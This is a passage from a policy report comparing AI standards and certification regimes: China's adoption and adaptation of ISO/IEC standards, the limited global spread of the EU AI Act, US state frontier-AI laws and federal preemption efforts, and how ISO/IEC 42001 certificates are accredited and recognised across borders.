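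China had 344 published or planned AI standards in December 2025, up from 280 in July, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). This growth shows how much China wants to standardise, but comparing individual documents helps to establish how closely the texts follow international standards, which the count does not measure.

### From ISO/IEC 42001 to Chinese labels

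| Chinese document | International source | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45081-2024, AI management | ISO/IEC 42001 | Same content, different title |
| GB/T 46347-2025, AI risk management | ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | Borrows the process, adds grades |
| Planned standard on generative AI risks | ISO/IEC TS 25568, still a draft | Borrows the framework, rewrites the requirements |
| GB 45438-2025, labels for AI content | None among its required references | Written for Chinese regulations |

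SAMR and SAC issued China's AI management system standard, *GB/T 45081-2024*, in November 2024, less than a year after ISO/IEC 42001 came out. Its foreword, in a vendor's rough translation, describes it as equivalent to ISO/IEC 42001 and lists only one editorial change, to the title. A company that already runs its AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore shouldn't need a different system for China.

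China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 only as a recommended standard, and CEN and CENELEC have adopted it too, so its adoption sets China apart from Europe less than it might seem. Adopting a management standard also commits a government to little, because companies still choose many of their own controls.

GB/T 46347-2025, published in October 2025, departs further from its sources. It grades how well an organisation manages AI risks, in six areas:

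1. planning its risk management;
2. communicating about risks;
3. assessing them;
4. treating them, for example by changing the system;
5. monitoring them;
6. reviewing how well the whole process works.

A scoring system then places the organisation on a scale from "initial" to "optimisation". Suppose the Melbourne company that sells hiring software looks for bias before every release but never checks whether its fixes worked. It might score well on assessment and badly on monitoring. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not show this difference, because it has no grades.

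SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) traces the standard to three sources: China's identical version of ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management; ISO/IEC 23894, which applies the same approach to AI; and a Chinese framework for AI safety from TC260. Organisations must consider risks including discrimination, invasions of privacy, deepfakes and "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already like or agree with.

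SESEC's report on the December meeting describes GB/T 46347 as neither an adoption nor a modification of ISO/IEC 23894. The EU similarly began its own risk standard after adopting ISO/IEC 23894. But the European draft covers the risks of particular AI systems, while the Chinese standard rates the organisation. The hiring-software company could probably use much of the same risk process for both, but a good Chinese grade wouldn't show that its software meets EU law.

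CESI has announced pilot assessments in software, internet services, finance and the defence industry. The standard is voluntary, but SESEC expects large Chinese customers to start asking suppliers for a grade. That is plausible, since a bank that has a grade may want its suppliers to have one too. However, the pilots alone don't show that foreign suppliers need a grade.

The planned standard on generative AI risks is a better test of China's willingness to follow international texts, because China is leading the international work on the same subject. The national standard's main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, also contribute to the ISO/IEC document. At the December meeting, one of them said the national standard would borrow the international framework, but that the international technical specifications were unlikely to suit China as written. The changes would be too large for the standard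 to count as even a modified adoption. Many of the Chinese experts wanted to publish the national standard before the international text was finished.

China can therefore lead the writing of an international standard and still decide not to use it at home. Chinese leadership at ISO is weak evidence that Chinese rules are about to become global ones. If Chinese experts could write their domestic requirements into the international text, they wouldn't need such a different version for China.

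### Rules for what AI shows the public

GB 45438-2025, which took effect on 1 September 2025, requires labels on AI-generated content. The cyberspace authority proposed it, and the only other standard that it treats as essential is China's character-encoding standard. It is very specific:

- A label on an image must be text at the edge or in a corner, at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side. For a picture 1,000 pixels high and 1,500 wide, that means letters at least 50 pixels tall.
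- A label on a video must appear from the first frame and stay for at least two seconds.
- Audio must carry a spoken notice or a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is "AI" in Morse code.
- The file must also contain a hidden label under the keyword "AIGC". It records whether the content is certainly, possibly or only suspected to be AI-generated, which company produced it, and a number that identifies it.

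China's labeling requirements for AI-generated content implement its regulations on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). Companies probably won't choose to follow them widely outside China, because a developer can easily leave the labels off there.

TC260 is drafting more security requirements for generative AI alongside new regulations. One mandatory standard will cover services that imitate human companions. The cyberspace authority published draft rules for these services in December 2025 and final rules in April 2026, and the standard must now be revised to match the final rules. Its drafters expect approval in April 2027. They have argued about children, users who become too dependent on the service, and how users can delete what it stores about them. Other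 projects on the agenda of TC260's spring meeting cover AI that writes code, secure training data and ways to detect synthetic content (SESEC, 2026).

A second mandatory standard would cover AI agents, which can operate other software for a user. It would require human intervention in high-risk operations and a way to shut an agent down in an emergency. According to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), some participants objected that nobody had clearly defined an agent and that binding rules might come too early.

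However, TC260's new AI security group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. SESEC also considers a proposed TC260 guideline on AI users' personal information consistent with EU law, American guidance and the international privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701. Foreign companies can comment on draft standards, but the regulations those standards support already determine much of their required content.

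SC42 also writes standards to support Chinese law. In December 2025 it published three recommended standards on large AI models, GB/T 45288, for the regulations on synthetic media and generative AI. They set general requirements, testing methods and a way to rate model providers. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped write the first two.

### Who may certify, and what

China Compulsory Certification (CCC) is the main certificate for foreign manufacturers. Products on the official list can't be imported or sold in China without it, and only government-designated certifiers may issue it. By January 2026 the list had 106 product types in 17 categories, and recent additions included power banks and helmets for electric bikes. CNCA writes the rules certifiers apply.

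Manufacturers could declare their own compliance for some products on the list. In January 2026 SAMR ended this option for 16 of them, including electric drills, welding machines, car seats, seat belts and vehicle lights (SESEC, 2026). Certifiers were to take applications from 1 July 2026, and manufacturers have until the end of the year to replace their declarations with certificates. Any remaining declarations become invalid on 1 January 2027, but goods that left the factory under a valid one may stay on sale.

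SAMR said the return to third-party certification would improve oversight of product quality. It has also had trouble with fake marks and fraudulent certification, and in March 2026 it began a trial of traceable QR codes on the CCC mark for 11 types of product, according to SESEC's *SAMR 2026 Q1* (2026). The return to certification applies to Chinese and foreign manufacturers alike, so it isn't evidence of discrimination. It gives designated certifiers more work and the authorities more control, and it shows that a country can move back from self-declaration to certification.

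None of the 16 products is an AI system, and China doesn't seem to have a compulsory certificate for AI in general. But several narrower schemes are already running:

- **Grades for AI devices.** Under GB/Z 177-2026, phones, computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and earphones can receive one of four levels of intelligence, though the highest is still undefined. In July 2026, 66 devices from 17 companies received the first Level 3 certificates, according to Caixin's *China Issues First Level 3 Certifications Under AI Device Grading System* (2026).
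- **Qualifications for AI security firms.** China's information security evaluation centre issued a guide in June 2026 for firms that want its lowest-numbered qualification, level one (CNITSEC's *信息安全服务资质申请与维持指南（人工智能安全类一级）* (2026)).
- **Assessments of AI chips.** In May 2026 the same centre and a state secrecy body added AI chips to their list of "secure and reliable" technology, part of a campaign to replace Western products, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips* (2026).
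- **Certificates for AI management.** The China Quality Certification Centre awarded its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to Alibaba Cloud in August 2024, before the Chinese version of the standard existed (CQC (2024)).

The device grades measure how capable a product is, so a Level 3 phone isn't necessarily safer than a Level 2 phone. SESEC's *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products* (2026) found that the grades draw almost entirely on existing Chinese standards rather than international ones, and that the government had announced no plan to promote the grades abroad.

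Alibaba Cloud's certificate is the most international of these. It was also the first AI management certificate from IQNET, an international network of certifiers, and that link should make it easier to use with foreign customers. A Chinese certifier can therefore certify a Chinese company to an international standard, with a foreign network's name on the certificate.

China may still regulate how its certifiers do such work. CNCA rules for ISO 9001 certification already set requirements for certifiers, their staff and each stage of an audit. They also require certification to align with the country's economic and social development, according to Lexis China's *CNCA Issues New Version of the Rules for Quality Management System Certification* (2025). These rules cover only quality management, but CNCA could write similar ones for AI management if those certificates became common.

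### Taking Chinese standards abroad

More than 100 Chinese experts take part in the ISO/IEC committee on AI. They lead its working groups on data and on computational methods, and by December 2025 they had led work on six published documents and were leading work on five more. The published documents cover topics such as data quality and how to measure whether a system classifies things correctly. They are useful technical texts, but they don't cover what a government should allow. Government guidelines from 2024 included a target for China to take part in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026.

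Chinese exporters' more immediate problems are poor alignment with international standards and difficulty adapting to foreign rules. CESI discussed both on 8 April 2026 with officials and more than 30 senior figures and experts from research institutes and companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and Xiaomi. The meeting concluded that standards had become critical for access to foreign markets. These concerns suggest that the companies did not expect the rest of the world to adopt Chinese standards soon.

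Three months later, China launched a more ambitious project, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai on 16 July to found it, and eight more countries joined soon afterwards. Most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, including Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. WAICO has a decision-making council and a secretariat.

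WAICO's role in standards is unclear. RCC, a communications body of former Soviet countries, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions, and Caixin's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) connects WAICO with China's ambition to lead global AI standards. But *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes its aims only as cooperation and global governance. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists its priorities as training and access to technology, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN, and leaves open whether members will end up with Chinese-led standards.

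Many of the members have little AI industry of their own, so they might well accept Chinese standards along with Chinese technology and training. But membership doesn't require them to. Indonesia, a founding member, has also promised to accept American certificates for medical devices and medicines. Governments that want investment from both China and the United States have good reason to avoid choosing between them.

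### Recognition deals

In June 2026, SAMR reported 15 multilateral recognition agreements and 159 bilateral cooperation documents with more than 40 countries and regions, according to SESEC's May and June newsletter (2026). SAMR also claimed that the "one test, multiple acceptance" system covered regions with more than 95% of the world's economic output.

However, that system relies on international schemes run by the IEC. SAMR has recommended 84 Chinese certifiers and inspection bodies for these schemes. Together, these bodies issue more than 10,000 certificates and reports a year for electrical equipment, electronic components and renewable energy products, though none of these figures concerns AI. China therefore gets its widest recognition by joining an existing network, much as supporters of accreditation would predict.

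In 2026 China signed new memoranda with Britain, Spain and Pakistan, but these cover sharing information and building expertise, not accepting each other's certificates. SAMR, China's market regulator, plans recognition projects with countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure and trade programme, and with its partners in a large Asia-Pacific trade agreement.

Even friendly governments still require repeated tests. In May 2026, officials and experts from China, Russia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan met in Xi'an and discussed the lack of mutual recognition of testing and certification among their countries. They agreed to compare standards regularly, develop joint laboratories and work towards mutual recognition of standards through selected projects. AI was on the agenda, and all four countries joined WAICO two months later. These neighbours would be among the most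 likely to accept China's certificates if it were already at the centre of a rival certification system.

Chinese certifiers can also work abroad without an agreement between governments. By the end of 2025, six of them had 25 foreign branches in 19 countries. Another 28 had permission from foreign bodies to run certification projects covering 35 countries and regions. This helps Chinese exporters, who can use a certifier they know. But the certificate may still be for a foreign standard, so the certifiers' expansion doesn't necessarily spread Chinese standards.

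### A rival system, or international texts with local control?

The argument that China is building a rival system rests partly on Chinese officials' stated aims. At the December meeting, Yang Lei of CESI described a move from an "open-loop" AI industry, dependent on foreign chips, models and tests, to a "closed-loop" one that supplies all of these at home. The chip assessments, the device grades and the eagerness to publish a generative AI standard ahead of the international one all fit that plan, and WAICO gives China somewhere to promote the results. China also has less reason to rely on foreign testing now that the United States has excluded many Chinese laboratories.

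The other reading is that China uses international texts where they suit it and keeps certification under domestic control. ISO/IEC 42001 is the clearest evidence, along with the ISO 31000 process inside GB/T 46347 and China's use of the IEC's schemes. CNCA's rules for ISO 9001 show that a government can adopt a standard word for word and still decide how certifiers apply it.

The second reading fits the present evidence better, but not for every subject. Drezner's comparison of what governments gain and lose from common standards helps explain why. A common management standard helps Chinese exporters and requires the government to give up very little. A common standard for what chatbots may say would require it to give up some control over information, which it values far more than the convenience of foreign developers. China will therefore probably keep using international texts for AI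 management while writing its own content rules.

A rival system would also need foreign users, and so far there is little sign of them. That would change if WAICO members wrote GB/T 46347 into their own laws, or required a Chinese assessment before a hospital or bank could buy an AI system. If Indonesia did so, a Melbourne company selling in Jakarta would have to deal with a Chinese standard even if it sold nothing in China.

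## Are companies and legislatures outside the EU following the AI Act?

A small share of the world's large companies say they follow the EU's AI Act. Several governments have borrowed its idea of sorting AI systems by risk, but fewer have copied its assessment system. U.S. states with laws on the most powerful AI models have mostly followed California rather than the EU.

### What researchers expected

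In 2022, while the Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that parts of it would spread beyond the EU. They thought companies would probably sell the EU version elsewhere for medical devices, some software for managing workers, certain legal technology and some systems that sort people by biometric traits. They expected less spread for credit scoring and government systems, because those markets are more regional. The Melbourne companies' heart monitor and hiring software are both close to the products they expected companies to sell in the EU version elsewhere.

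They also assessed each requirement and thought risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were the most likely to spread. Including record-keeping is debatable, since a developer may be able to switch it off outside Europe with a cheap regional setting. They gave labels on AI-generated content only a modest chance of spreading, though customers might think a company dishonest if it removed them elsewhere. They estimated that high-risk systems made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market, so even a strong effect would leave most AI products unaffected.

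Siegmann and Anderljung added to Bradford's reasons why foreign legislatures might copy EU law, noting that the EU could promote its model in international bodies or trade deals. They expected China to copy more than the United States would, because China had borrowed from EU laws before. China has since written its rules on AI content mainly to fit its own regulations, which gives their prediction little support so far.

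Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* was more doubtful. It expected the effect abroad to vary widely between industries and argued that Europe alone would not set a comprehensive international standard for AI.

The Act's spread to other countries could also do harm. The Act treats an AI system as a product that must meet certain requirements before sale, and product-safety law usually measures risk as the likelihood of an injury multiplied by its severity. That measure works better for a patch that might burn the wearer than for hiring software that slightly disadvantages older applicants at a thousand employers, because each rejection looks minor and unfair treatment is hard to quantify. The Act also leaves companies and private standards bodies to turn broad legal phrases into technical requirements. A country that copied the Act would get these weaknesses too, perhaps without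 the courts and data protection law that partly make up for them in the EU.

*Risk without borders*, from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, makes a similar point about deliberate misuse of AI. It lists nine such risks and finds that the Act deals thoroughly with only one, state surveillance. Four others, including biological weapons and autonomous weapons, get no direct coverage. Some of these gaps are sensible in the EU, where other laws already forbid the conduct or leave it to national governments. But a country that copies the Act is unlikely to adopt the EU's other laws as well.

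### How many companies cite the Act

The best figures on companies come from *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the news company's charity, and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. It covers 2,972 mostly large companies. Only 13% publicly said they followed a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those named the EU's AI Act. That is about 7% of the sample, or roughly 205 companies.

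In July 2026 the Foundation published a further analysis, which gave the sample size as 2,973. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports the Foundation's finding that 47% of the companies citing the Act were headquartered outside the EU. The Foundation called this a Brussels effect that was "not yet broad-based" but visible and significant.

The 47% is less impressive than it sounds because most companies in the sample are based outside the EU. Only 676 are from Europe excluding Britain, and some of those are Swiss or Norwegian. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that at least 16% of EU companies cited the Act, compared with about 4% of the others.

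The non-EU companies that cite the AI Act are mostly the ones Bradford's theory would predict. Nearly 40% are information technology firms, and another 29% are communications or financial firms. American companies make up 35%, the largest share of any country, and one in five American IT firms in the sample cites the Act. These companies tend to have many European customers.

### Why citing a law is not complying with it

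The researchers had a language model read companies' public documents and record only what the documents explicitly stated, and people then checked at least 10% of the sample. Companies could also correct their own entries. This is a reasonable way to study what thousands of companies disclose, but it can't show what they do, because a company can mention the Act in its annual report without changing any product. It may also miss companies that follow the Act without disclosing it.

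The same data give some reason for doubt. Across the whole sample, 12.4% of companies reported a policy to ensure human oversight of their AI systems, and 2.7% reported a formal register of their AI models. A company without such a register may struggle to work out which of its systems are high-risk. Companies that cite the Act do better on strategy and board oversight, and among them, non-EU companies do better than EU ones. But even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four check whether their AI could harm employees' rights, according to Hajdari.

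Hajdari also writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. Being headquartered outside the EU doesn't show that a company has no obligation, because an American firm with German customers may be preparing to obey a law that applies to it. For there to be a de facto Brussels effect, the firm would also have to follow the Act's rules when serving customers in Texas, which the survey did not measure.

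No one can yet properly measure whether companies outside the EU are following the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, because those rules don't apply until December 2027. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that companies may find it too complicated and legally risky to run separate AI governance systems for different markets. That is plausible for policies and committees, which cost little to extend to another country. It is less plausible for products, since the same article acknowledges that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services.

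Companies have also withheld or delayed AI products in the EU. Apple held back Apple Intelligence features from iPhones there in 2024 and released them the following spring. Meta has not let companies based in the EU use some of its Llama models that handle images. But Apple blamed the EU's competition law for large digital platforms, and Meta's main dispute was about data protection. These cases are therefore weak evidence about the AI Act, though they show that companies will treat Europe separately if they dislike its rules.

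The duties on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025, so they provide slightly better evidence of whether companies outside the EU are following the Act. Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have voluntarily aligned themselves with at least parts of the EU's code of practice for these models. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so if the EU's rules lead it to test that model for dangerous abilities, customers elsewhere benefit too. Siegmann and Anderljung thought separate versions of this sort of product would be expensive.

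Companies may follow the AI Act only as far as the EU can make them. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which anyone in the world could read. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found that some had published only a paragraph or two, far less than the law demands. At the time, the Commission could not yet enforce this requirement. If companies do this little to comply in the EU, the Act will have little effect elsewhere.

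### Five countries compared

The table compares four countries outside the EU's legal system with Norway, which is taking over the Act itself.

| Country | Risk tiers | Mandatory conformity assessment | Foreign certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Extra duties for "high-impact" systems | No; outside certification is optional | None required, so none to accept |
| Japan | None | No | None required, so none to accept |
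| Brazil (2024 Senate bill) | Excessive, high and lower risk | No certificate; developers assess the impact of high-risk systems | None required, so none to accept |
| Vietnam | High, medium and low risk | Yes for high-risk systems, with outside certification for those the government lists | Depends on which foreign assessors Vietnam recognises |
| Norway | The EU's | The EU's | Accepts those of EU notified bodies once the Act is part of its law |

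South Korea is the clearest example of a country that borrows the EU's categories without its certification. Legislators passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in 2026. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, developers of high-impact systems file a risk review with the science ministry, but the law does not require a third-party audit. Officials mostly act after a system is on the market. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), whereas the EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

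The Melbourne company's hiring software won't need an outside assessor or a certificate in either Korea or the EU, so CEPA overstates the contrast when it says start-ups in the EU must pay auditors before they launch anything. Korea's rules are still lighter, because they don't require the EU's technical file and formal declaration. The difference is greater for facial recognition and medical devices, although a medical device would still have to meet Korea's ordinary medical device rules.

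Japan has borrowed even less. Its 2025 AI law promotes AI research and use, and the government relies on guidance and companies' voluntary cooperation. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in late 2024 that looks much more like the AI Act, with a list of forbidden uses and a high-risk tier. Industry opposition weakened some of the high-risk provisions before the bill went to the lower house.

Vietnam has gone furthest of the four. Its AI law, passed in December 2025, has applied since March 2026. It requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, and some need a certificate from an assessor that the authorities have registered or recognised. If the government adds hiring software to the systems that need a certificate, the Melbourne company could need one in Vietnam for a product that it is allowed to assess itself in the EU. The EU's approach would then have spread, but exporters would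 have to pay for more certification than in the EU.

Norway will accept certificates from EU notified bodies because it belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to a few neighbouring countries. The treaty that created the area predates the AI Act by three decades. Switzerland, which stayed outside the area, has rejected the Act's approach and plans to adjust its existing laws to fit a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights.

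### Does the Act have few imitators?

CEPA found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting frameworks similar to the AI Act. Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025. CEPA also singled out Peru for passing two AI laws that resemble the EU's, though analysts doubted that Peru could enforce them. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Japan had all chosen lighter approaches. CEPA attributes the limited uptake to the Act's complexity, its cost to companies before launch, and the EU's decision to legislate before international talks had produced much agreement.

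There are good objections to this view. CEPA's list leaves out Vietnam. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* cites Chile as one country whose legislators have drawn on the Act. India's policymakers have looked to the Act's risk-based approach and human oversight rules, according to Real Instituto Elcano. Even the Center for Data Innovation (2026), a hostile source, describes the Act as increasingly a global reference point, though the Center has some reason to play up the EU's influence because it wants poorer countries to write their own, more flexible rules.

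Part of the disagreement is about what counts as imitation. The Act has quite a few imitators if a high-risk tier is enough, but of the four countries outside the EU's legal system, only Vietnam also requires a conformity assessment before sale. None of the four has promised to accept a notified body's certificate for AI. This selective borrowing fits Crum's account, in which governments watch each other's experiments and keep what suits them, better than it fits the stronger versions of the Brussels effect.

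The EU's decision in 2026 to postpone the Act's high-risk duties probably didn't help the Act spread abroad. Before the package of changes containing the delay passed, Real Instituto Elcano warned that it risked damaging the EU's reputation. Legislators elsewhere, in Brazil for example, will also have to wait until 2028 for much evidence from Europe on what these assessments cost or whether they catch problems.

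It is harder to find a foreign bill that the postponement changed. South Korea's law was already in force, and Vietnam passed its own a few weeks after the Commission proposed the delay. In May 2026 Colorado did weaken a law much like the EU's high-risk rules, before the law took effect. The new version relies on notices to the people affected, and EPIC, an American privacy group, says it drops many safety and testing requirements. But Colorado was under pressure at home, because the US Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had gone to court over the original law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The EU's delay may have given opponents of such laws another argument, but it doesn't seem to have decided any of these outcomes.

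### California's law and its copies

California may have more influence on AI rules in the United States than the EU does. Siegmann and Anderljung mentioned this possibility in 2022. Three states now have laws on frontier AI, the most powerful general-purpose models.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common themes of these laws and a third in Illinois. But details differ,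 such as the deadline for reporting an incident, which is normally 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53. New York's governor then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to the Californian text. In July 2026, Illinois's governor signed a law modelled on the other two and presented it as part of a national framework that states would build because Congress had not (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

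Developers have strong reasons to use one safety policy across the United States. They can't easily train one model for Californians and another for Texans, and a framework published for California is available to everyone. Making a second version would cost a lot and save almost nothing. Where two states set different reporting deadlines, a developer can meet both by keeping to the shorter one.

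That doesn't prove that California changed what the companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 became law, so the state partly made existing practice mandatory. California's influence would be easier to see in a developer that had no framework or wanted to drop one. New York's law also doesn't take effect until 2027.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

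Carmakers had to meet California's emissions limits because federal law let the state set its own. States' authority over AI developers is less settled, and for most of the past year the federal government has been trying to stop states from regulating them.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, proposed a statement that federal law could implicitly override a state AI law like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that neither the president nor the agency had the power to override such laws. Broadband Breakfast points out that none of the three moves was a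 statute.

Congress first moved in much the same direction. A draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was narrower. It would have stopped states from adding duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors wanted uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

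By the autumn, a coalition of safety and consumer groups was citing that summer's incidents with AI agents in a letter asking the Senate for compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed (ARI, 2026). In November Trahan rewrote the FRONTIER Act along those lines, so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the rewritten bill with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, and found that none of the three would override stronger state laws.

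None of these bills is law, and earlier bills have moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of the House in January, which should help the bills that protect state laws. If Congress sets a minimum based on what the states already require, it will be following the states, as it followed California on exhaust rules.

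### Audits, licences and certificates

California and New York require developers to publish and report information, but neither requires a certificate. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Like a management-system certificate, such an audit could confirm that a developer follows its safety policy without showing that a particular model is safe.

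| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who checks from outside |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Nobody, unless the developer chooses to |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed | Nobody, unless the developer chooses to |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed | An independent auditor, every year |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations, with approval required before release |
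| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| White House accord | Nonbinding | External auditors that the companies hire |

In the newest case, shown in the last row, the White House's AI task force and the leading companies agreed on 3 December to an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) names the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They will choose their own auditors, an arrangement that worked badly when polluting factories in Gujarat used it.

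The MONITOR Act comes closest to what the EU does for its riskiest products, since a developer would need a government licence, based on the work of outside bodies, to release an advanced model. The requirement would raise the question of whether a verification organisation in London or Paris could do that work. American regulators and European laboratories have argued about a similar question before, over electrical goods.

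## Do private AI certificates carry across borders?

Many AI companies already pay for certificates that no law requires. The best known is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. Accreditation makes this certificate more likely to be accepted abroad than those from rival private schemes, although the worldwide accreditation arrangement does not yet seem to list the standard.

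### From a Melbourne audit to a Munich hospital

Suppose the Munich hospital wants to buy the Melbourne company's hiring software and asks for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The company could go to Intertek SAI Global, the first certifier accredited for this work in Australia and New Zealand, according to JASANZ's *Celebrating out first AI Management System Accreditation*.

The company first writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen and justifies leaving out the others. This document sets the scope of the certificate. The auditors then read the company's procedures, judge whether the company is ready, and come back to check that it follows those procedures. They return every year, and in the third year the company needs a full new audit.

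For the hiring software, auditors might ask who approves updates, whether anyone assessed the risk of rejecting qualified women, and what the company did about the last complaint. They would want to see records of bias tests but would not normally run the tests themselves.

Since July 2025, certifiers have had a rulebook for these audits, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds to the general rules for management-system certifiers. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces many of its clauses:

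- An auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year with AI systems.
- The team as a whole must know every control in the standard's annex. It must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system.
- The certifier may not advise the client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or do its internal audits.
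- The certifier may hire individual auditors but may not outsource the work to another organisation.
- Before the audit, the client must declare anything it won't show, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't do a proper audit without it, the audit has to wait.
- The certificate must give the version of the statement of applicability, and make clear that it does not authorise labels on products or services.

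One year of experience with AI is not much for someone auditing the developer of an advanced model. Until the end of 2027, lead auditors may also substitute information-security audits for the AI audits they would otherwise need. This is understandable, since few people had led an AI audit when the standard came out, but it means some early certificates rely on auditors with fairly little AI expertise.

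The hospital should ask for the statement of applicability along with the certificate. Otherwise it can't tell whether the company left out, say, the control on telling users about incidents.

### Does the worldwide arrangement cover it?

Accreditation bodies in at least seven countries, including Britain, the Netherlands, Canada, India and Australia, now run programmes for ISO/IEC 42001. Singapore's started on 17 February 2025, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* describes an American programme that uses ISO/IEC 42006. In November 2025, EA, the association of European accreditation bodies, made ISO/IEC 42006 mandatory for accrediting ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers (EA, 2025). Accreditation bodies on several continents are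 therefore starting to apply the same rules.

The worldwide arrangement seems to be further behind. It covers management-system certification in general, but two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates count as "equivalent", and not just "equally reliable", only if the arrangement lists that standard separately. The table on IAF's old website lists standards for information security, food safety and bribery prevention, but none for AI management.

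Global ACI may have added AI management to its recognition arrangement since it took over from IAF in January 2026, but there is little sign of it. The two new entries it recognised for Europe in April covered cash-and-carry wholesalers and the carbon footprint of products, according to EA (2026). That summer, ANAB's list of its international recognitions did not include AI management either. APAC's regional arrangement does include it, which may help the Melbourne company in Singapore but not in Munich.

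Around the time of Global ACI's April meeting, DAkkS, the German accreditation body, said that the federal economics ministry would decide whether it joined at all. DAkkS added that acceptance depends on a law or contract that refers to the arrangement. The hospital needs only a contract, in which it can ask for an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and name the accreditation bodies it trusts, whether or not they are on Global ACI's list.

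Certifiers still seek accreditation in more than one country, although the principle of "accredited once, accepted everywhere" was supposed to make this unnecessary. UKAS gave BSI, the British standards and certification company, its first accreditation for the standard after a pilot. BSI also has Dutch accreditation, and BSI (2026) announced in March that it had added an American one. It may have found that American customers prefer an American mark. Its clients don't have to go through three audits, but they will presumably pay for BSI's extra assessments through its fees.

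### Who holds a certificate

There seems to be no reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and so no breakdown by country. The 2024 ISO Survey figures that Global STD charted cover 16 standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. In April 2026 BSI wrote that "only a small number of organizations" had a certificate, though as a certifier it has some reason to present its clients as a select group. The list of accreditation programmes shows where companies can easily get an accredited certificate, but it is a poor guide to how many have one.

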